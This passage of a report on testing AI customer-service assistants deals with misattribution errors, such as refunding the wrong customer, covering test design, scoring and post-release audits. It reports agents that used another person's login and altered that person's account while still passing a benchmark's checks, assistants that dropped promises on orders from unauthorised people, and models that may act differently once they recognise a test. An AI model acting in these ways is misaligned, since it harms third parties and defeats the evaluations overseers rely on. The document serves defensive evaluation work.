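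The review also includes a bug much like the ChatGPT one. Developers had designed an application for one person on one computer, but two people ran separate sessions of it on a shared server. Both sessions used the same cache, which didn't distinguish between them.

The evidence for the three settings is limited. Only seven of the 118 risks concerned healthcare or other care, six concerned households and one concerned vehicles, and these counts cover every type of risk, not just attribution errors. Most of the 118 are based on a study's own evidence, but that includes experiments and benchmarks as well as users' accounts. Chen, Lu and colleagues also excluded studies that didn't identify a risk, so the share of studies that found a problem doesn't measure how common the problem is.

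### Why these reports give no rate

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent failures and security weaknesses, including 92 failures that involved no attacker. They warn that the records can't be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agent runs they came from. Their employer sells security products for agents and so has an interest in how serious the problem looks, which makes this caution to their credit.

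The counts also depend on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 came from one security research website. Searches miss incidents too. Wang and colleagues found 695 relevant incidents in two public databases, then checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected. Of those 280, 23 were relevant, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

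Many errors never reach a database. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined feedback on a scribe that 470 physicians used in 50,123 consultations at a large US hospital system. The physicians commented on 467 of these consultations. After removing comments unrelated to safety, the researchers grouped 37 of the rest under misattributed statements and mistaken identities.

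Dividing 37 by 50,123 gives about 7 in 10,000, but this isn't an error rate. Of the 470 physicians, 415 sent no comments and one sent 151. Physicians can correct a wrong name without reporting it, or fail to notice it. The 37 also include some errors that don't involve mixing people up.

Hospital data on wrong-patient orders suggest how much voluntary reports could undercount errors. One count based on cancelled and repeated orders implied more than 80 times as many errors per hospital each month as staff had reported voluntarily, although the two figures come from different hospitals. No comparable automatic count exists for AI assistants.

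Checking a sample of an assistant's work avoids some of these problems. Medical Economics (2026) describes an evaluation in which physicians reviewed 356 of the 7,545 notes that a scribe had drafted for 31 physicians. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5% and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%, though 94.7% of the notes had no significant errors. The review gives error rates for one scribe, but none of the three categories is specific to facts about the wrong person.

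Even a complete log may not show where an instruction or fact came from. sg4tech's *Claude user role is not human* (2026) found that 86.7% of the entries labelled "user" in one developer's Claude Code history were probably not typed by a person. Most of these were tool results or text inserted by Claude Code, which it labels "user" by design. An investigator who relied on the label would attribute them all to the user.

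Similarly, the shop's ordinary sales log would show that the assistant took 15% off Chloe's order, but not which notes it had read, so nobody could tell a retrieval fault from a mis-binding. Public records contain even less. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for the tools an agent could use, but it is blank or "unknown" in all 487 records.

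## Tests to run before deployment

A shop that tests its assistant in a simulation writes every promise itself, so it knows which customer each refund and discount belongs to. It can then trace a wrong action to the customer it came from, which it can't do with an ordinary sales log. It can also change the number of open promises while keeping everything else the same.

### One shop at four loads

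Each episode of the test contains 80 short conversations with 80 customers, about 24,000 tokens in total, and leaves the assistant with 1, 5, 20 or 80 open commitments. When there are five commitments, five conversations end in a promise and the other 75 are questions about sizes or opening hours that need no follow-up. Then one promise, the target, falls due, for example because a coat reaches the warehouse, and the assistant has to act on it with the tools it will have in the real shop.

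The harmless conversations are as long as the ones with promises, so the text is the same length at every load. The target conversation also stays in the same position. Since position affects recall, the shop should repeat the test with the target near the start, in the middle and near the end. Wei and colleagues built their chats similarly. They filled unused steps with unrelated messages so that the trigger always came at the same step for a given delay, and they automatically checked that the filler never mentioned the promise.

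The filler should resemble the rest of the text. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents LongBioBench, which hides facts about one invented person among the biographies of others. On this benchmark, hard tasks became easier when the surrounding text was unrelated, and models retrieved numbers more easily than other facts. A test that hides only dollar amounts in pages from a novel would therefore probably overstate the assistant's ability, so some promises should concern a colour or a gift message.

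The shop then makes one thing harder at a time:

| Factor | Easy version | Hard version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | All names and orders are clearly different | Another customer has almost the same name and order as the target |
| Interleaving | Each customer's messages form one block | Messages from several customers alternate |
| Updates | The target promise never changes | The shop changes it, or the customer cancels or reinstates it |
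| Delay | The promise falls due the same day | It falls due three weeks later, in a new session |

An all-easy baseline plus four conditions that each make one factor hard gives five conditions at each load, or 20 in total. Testing every combination would take 64. The smaller design could miss an interaction, such as similar names causing trouble only after a cancellation, so the shop should add any combination it expects to see often.

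The effect of delay is hard to isolate because a longer wait usually brings more text. Wei and colleagues' short chats had ten steps and their long ones had 29. The shop can test the effect of delay alone by keeping the text the same, moving the simulated date forward and starting a new session, so that the assistant has to rely on its saved notes.

A few checks will show whether the test itself works. Liu and Gabriel ran PM-Bench with a player scripted to look at every source and do every task on time, and they accepted the simulated week only if the player could complete everything. The shop should also run the assistant with only the target conversation, to confirm that it nearly always succeeds, and again without that conversation, to confirm that it fails. If it still gives the right discount without the conversation, the discount is too easy to guess.

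### Tracing each wrong action

Every value in an episode should belong to one customer, and old values should be unique too. Suppose the shop owes Mr Khan a refund of $43.10, which it raised from $38.60, and owes Mr Kahn $51.90. When Mr Khan's refund falls due, the scoring works like this:

| What the assistant does | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Refunds Mr Khan $43.10 | Correct |
| Refunds Mr Khan $51.90 | Swap, wrong action |
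| Refunds Mr Kahn $43.10 | Swap, wrong creditor |
| Refunds Mr Khan $38.60 | Outdated value |
| Does nothing | Omission |
| Refunds Mr Khan $47.25, which appears nowhere | Invention |
| Asks Mr Khan to confirm the amount | Question, counted separately |

If both men were due $43.10, the second row would look like a success. The tools must also let the agent make mistakes. In PM-Bench, completed tasks disappear from the menu but cancelled ones stay, so an agent can still carry out a cancelled task and the scorer can record the error. PM-Bench also counts late actions separately from missed ones, and a shop will want to do the same for refunds.

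Ordinary software can score all of this from the tool calls, but a person or another model must judge whether a message asks for confirmation or merely mentions the refund. Wei and colleagues checked their model judge against a human using κ, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.94 on whether the assistant had asked the creditor if the promise still stood, but only 0.64 on whether it had reported dropping a promise and explained why. A shop should therefore base its main error counts on actions and have people check a sample of the messages.

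### Separating confusion from guessing

Some apparent swaps will be random guesses. Memory researchers estimate how many with a mixture model, but a shop can estimate this using its list of customers.

Suppose there are 20 open promises, one of them owed to a customer whose name resembles the target's. In 3,000 episodes, the assistant uses that customer's promise 27 times and the promises of the 18 others 18 times in total. If the errors on those 18 are random guesses, each customer attracts about one. The lookalike should attract about one as well, which leaves 26 errors that similarity probably caused. Random guessing would also have hit the right promise about once. (This assumes that guesses fall evenly, so the shop should shuffle the other customers between episodes.)

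To compare recall across loads, the shop can correct for lucky guesses with

corrected recall = (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*),

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *K* the number of open promises. A raw score of 80% becomes 75% with five promises and 79.7% with 80. The formula doesn't work for a single promise, because picking at random from a list of one is always right. For the release decision, the shop should use the uncorrected error rate, since a customer loses the same money whether the assistant guessed or got confused.

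### Auditing the other accounts

A correct refund for Mr Khan doesn't show that the agent left Mr Kahn's account alone. In 29 runs, So and colleagues found agents passing AppWorld's official check while using another person's login. AppWorld's checks accept changes to the other person's account as long as the user's own task comes out right. Of the 28 runs with detailed traces, the agent wrote something with the other person's login in 20, and the other account was different at the end in 19.

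The state audit restores the accounts as they were before and after the run and compares them row by row. The audit by So and colleagues included only rows that nobody but the account holder can write, such as orders and sent emails. They left out incoming payments and received emails, which can change for innocent reasons. As a control, they audited 675 runs in which the agent never saw another person's login, and found no changes.

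In the simulated shop, the audit can cover all 80 customers. Before each episode, the tester lists the changes that should happen, and any other change counts as an error even if the target got the right refund. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) is similarly strict. It counts each of its 555 business tasks as a success only if the agent meets that task's requirements for the result, the steps taken and company policy.

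The shop also needs a log of every record the assistant opens and every message it sends, with the customer number attached, because comparing accounts can't reveal that the assistant read somebody's address, passed on a password, or made a change and then reversed it. So and colleagues labelled each call with the account behind it, which let them catch agents that only read other people's mail. Gupta and colleagues looked for leaks in the agents' memory and internal messages as well as in the final result. The assistant is unlikely to check this itself. In one set of So and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 looked at the account's profile after entering the wrong account in only 5 of 116 runs.

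### How many clean episodes are enough

If an assistant fails in a proportion *p* of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean episodes, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would be clean. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes only about 300 clean episodes. A rate of 0.02% would keep all 50 promises right at least 99% of the time, and showing that the rate is below that takes about 15,000.

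A good assistant can still fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the ceiling, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. The shop could instead allow one failure in about 4,700 episodes, or two in 6,300, but it has to choose beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it adds episodes until the result looks acceptable.

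Running 3,000 episodes in each of the 20 conditions would take 60,000 episodes. A few hundred per condition are enough to find roughly where errors begin. The shop can then run 3,000 new episodes in each condition that matters for release. Testing several conditions doesn't require more episodes in each, provided that the assistant must pass them all, because an assistant whose error rate is above the ceiling in any one condition has less than a 5% chance of passing that one.

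A clean result is also weak evidence if the assistant behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that if a model recognises a test and uses one strategy throughout, further trials can't reveal more than that strategy does. The simulated customers should therefore write like real ones, with typos and changes of subject.

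### Episodes that fail together

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent episodes. Suppose the shop writes 30 scripts and runs each 100 times. If the assistant either always passes or always fails a given script, the test gives 30 independent results, not 3,000, and seeing no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much groups of related questions increase the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an average score. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large after allowing for the grouping. If the same happened in a test of 3,000 episodes, they would give about as much information as 330 independent ones. When a test has no failures, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, so it can't be used to estimate the uncertainty. It is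 safer to generate each episode with new names, values and wording, and to count related episodes as one.

A shop should check the results for each type of promise before it trusts the total, because the total can hide a type that the agent always fails. In Wei and colleagues' main results, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped 17% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, with a confidence interval from 0 to 50%. The interval is wide because there were only six types of promise, and always failing on one of them would produce the same average. One of the six was a flawed request that left out the text to post.

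When comparing two versions of an assistant, such as one with a ledger and one without, it helps to run both on the same episodes. Some episodes are harder than others, and pairing the results removes part of that variation. In one of Miller's examples, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance by a third. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being measured. Even a temperature of zero doesn't remove all the variation. When So and colleagues ran the same 35 tasks twice with Claude Sonnet 5 at that setting, it used the wrong login in 20 runs the first time and 14 the second.

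### Rare errors that cost a lot

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a shop that makes 10,000 promises a month would expect ten failures a month. This is a first approximation, because an outdated customer list could cause 200 errors in one afternoon and none for the rest of the year.

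The same failure rate can also be harmless or disastrous, depending on how much money each mistake loses. At 0.1%, wrong discounts of $10 cost the shop an average of one cent per promise, while misdirected refunds of $5,000 cost five dollars. Reducing the average loss from refunds to one cent would require a failure rate of 2 in a million, and demonstrating that rate would take about 1.5 million test episodes without a failure. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) makes a similar point about banks, where one wrong action can cause a large loss.

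Testing alone can't show that such errors are rare enough. For large refunds and changes of address, the software should check the customer number against the order record and block a mismatch, or ask an employee to approve the action. Adding these safeguards is manageable because a customer-support agent typically has only 5 to 15 tools, according to the same paper.

Rare errors are easier to study if the shop also counts the earlier steps that lead to them. An assistant will open the wrong record more often than it changes the wrong record, and the search will fetch the wrong note more often still. If the search fetched another customer's note for 2% of requests, and the assistant acted on such a note 1% of the time, it would act on the wrong note in 0.02% of requests. The shop could estimate both percentages with far fewer episodes than it needs to observe the final error directly. But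 it can't estimate the second percentage from a deliberately dangerous test, like So and colleagues' stress test, because agents misuse logins far more often in that test than after an ordinary search.

### Gaps in existing benchmarks

No published test described here does everything the shop needs:

| Test | Varies load? | Identifies owners? | Tests updates? | Audits side effects? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
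| Ravulapalli and Chadha, recall task | Yes, up to 64 pairs | Yes | No | No, the model takes no actions |
| Yang, Huang and colleagues, LongBioBench | Partly, longer texts contain more people | Yes | No | No, the model takes no actions |
| Yang, Zhu and colleagues, Muses-Bench | Yes, 2 to 20 people in one task | Yes | Not separately | Only leaks of protected information |
| Liu and Gabriel, PM-Bench | No, one fixed week | No, all tasks belong to one person | Yes, 11 changes | Partly, it counts actions that weren't due |
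| Wei and colleagues, workplace chats | No, one promise per chat | Yes | Yes, cancellations and reinstatements | No |
| So and colleagues, login tests | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues, PiSAs | No | Yes, and who may see each fact | No | Only leaks, including in messages and memory |

None of the tests both varies load and checks what happened to other people's accounts, and the one that compares accounts doesn't change a promise partway through. The easiest fix is probably to add promises to AppWorld, which already has 99 people with accounts and a working audit. Adding accounts, tools and permissions to a recall test would take more work.

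Someone also has to decide the right answer to each test, and people can disagree about it. In PiSAs, human annotators agreed 86.5% of the time with the benchmark's labels for which facts were appropriate to use, and 80.6% of the time with its labels for who could see them. A shop can avoid most such disagreements by writing down its rules first and using software to work out the correct action from them.

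### Does a simulated test predict real work?

One objection is that tests with invented promises may be poor predictors of how an agent performs with real customers. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite *HELMET* (2024) against tests that plant a fact in a long text, but newer results are mixed.

*CoPE* (2026) found that every method it compared did almost perfectly on two planted-fact tests at lengths of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, so those tests didn't reveal the considerable differences between the methods on real tasks. But in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026), models' scores on a planted-fact test had a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean an identical ranking) with their average on real tasks. The correlation for another synthetic test, OOLONG-synth, was only 0.17.

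The design of the test seems to explain part of the difference. Across 12 models, LongBioBench scores had a correlation of 0.853 with scores on HELMET's realistic tasks, but only 0.559 with scores on RULER, another synthetic test, older and with planted facts unrelated to the surrounding text. This is some support for using realistic filler, but 12 models is a small sample, and the two figures don't show how well RULER predicts performance on realistic work. Two tests can also correlate highly simply because large, recent models do better at everything.

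*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) applied a stricter method to tests of common sense. It compared 23 models from six families on these tests and on eight practical tasks. To check whether the tests could predict how unfamiliar models would do on the practical tasks, it left out one family at a time and predicted that family's results from the others. The tests consistently predicted performance on only a few of the tasks, and revised versions of the tests did no better.

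A shop can use this method on a small scale by running several models through both the simulation and a set of old customer cases, with the names changed and staff marking the right outcomes. It can then check whether the simulation predicts errors on the old cases better than a model's size or general benchmark scores do. If the simulation doesn't, the shop should rely more on the old cases, although real cases rarely have exactly 5, 20 or 80 open promises.

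### Remembering a promise without keeping it

Another objection is that an assistant may recall a promise perfectly and still do the wrong thing. On LongBioBench, three models got over 85% on tasks that mainly required finding facts, but no model got more than 66.5% on tasks that required simple reasoning about them, such as working out the difference between two people's ages. (The models date from 2025 or earlier.)

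Ravulapalli and Chadha give an identity that separates the two problems. Let *r* be the chance that the assistant retrieves everything it needs, *e*₁ the chance of a violation when it does, and *e*₀ the chance of a violation when it doesn't. Then

P(violation) = *r* *e*₁ + (1 − *r*) *e*₀.

Suppose retrieval succeeds 98% of the time, and violations follow 0.5% of successes and 40% of failures. The overall violation rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 1.3%. Raising retrieval to 99% would lower it to about 0.9%. Even perfect retrieval would leave 0.5%, so a shop that allows at most 0.1% would also have to fix the errors that occur after the assistant finds the promise.

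To measure *r*, the tester can copy the episode at the moment the promise falls due. In one copy the assistant acts, and in the other it answers a question about what the shop owes, to whom and on what condition. The copies are separate because the question might remind the assistant of the promise before it acts. The answer is an imperfect record of what the assistant would have used, but it distinguishes an assistant that can't find Mr Khan's refund from one that can find it but pays Mr Kahn instead.

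The calculation assumes that better retrieval leaves *e*₁ and *e*₀ unchanged, which may be false. A ledger made Wei and colleagues' assistants much better at remembering valid cancellations, but it also led them to drop promises when told to by people who had no authority to cancel them. Episodes in which retrieval succeeds may also be easier in other ways. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore suggest giving the assistant a retrieval aid in a random half of the episodes and scoring retrieval and actions separately. The test should include plenty of actions that the assistant ought to take, because an assistant that refuses everything commits no violations.

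### Setting a release limit

The shop should choose its ceiling first and then find the highest load at which the assistant stays below it. These invented results show the number of failures in 3,000 episodes per condition:

| Open promises | Baseline | Similar names | Interleaved | Updates | Long delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
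| 80 | 4 | 21 | 6 | 17 | 5 |

With a ceiling of 0.1%, the limit is five. Three failures in 3,000 is exactly 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.26%. The shop can't stop two customers from having similar names, so the clean baseline doesn't justify allowing 20 promises. It could test ten promises next, but until then it has no evidence for a limit of ten and shouldn't infer one from a curve drawn through the other points.

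The limit applies to the whole system the shop tested, including the model, the search, the saved notes, the ledger and the wording of the instructions. Even a small change in format calls for a new test, because agents tested by So and colleagues misused far fewer logins when the owner's name came at the start of a line instead of the end. The assistant should write its own ledger entries during the test, since a ledger the tester has filled in correctly can't show whether the assistant would put an entry under the wrong customer. It also helps to run the episodes with the software's safety checks off, to see how often the assistant makes a mistake, and with them on, to see how many mistakes get through.

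In a system with a ledger, load can mean either the total number of open promises or the number shown to the model. The shop may have 80 open promises while the software shows the model only the three that concern the current customer, so the test should record both numbers. If errors depend mainly on the number shown to the model, the shop can stay within its limit by filtering the ledger, without turning customers away. If a request would still take the assistant over the limit, the software should pass it to an employee with the relevant ledger entries.

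### Monitoring after release

Real customers will do things that the simulation left out, so the shop should keep auditing after release. For every action, the log should record the customer number, the notes the assistant read, the ledger entry it relied on and the number of promises open at the time. Staff can use these details to tell a search fault from a mis-binding and, eventually, to plot the real error rate against load.

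Staff can then check a random sample of completed promises against the order records. If they check 1,000 a month and the true error rate is at the 0.1% ceiling, they should find one error a month on average. They would find four or more in only about 2% of months, so it is reasonable to lower the limit and investigate when they find four in a month. A serious error, such as sending one customer's address to another, should prompt an investigation the first time it happens.

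The shop can also adapt the measure hospitals use for wrong-patient orders, by counting refunds and discounts that someone reverses and then repeats for a different customer within a few minutes. Both measures miss errors that nobody notices. The shop could catch some of those by adding a few fictional customers to the live system, because it would know exactly what they had been promised. It should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, the search or the format of the notes, and check the monthly sample more closely for a while afterwards.
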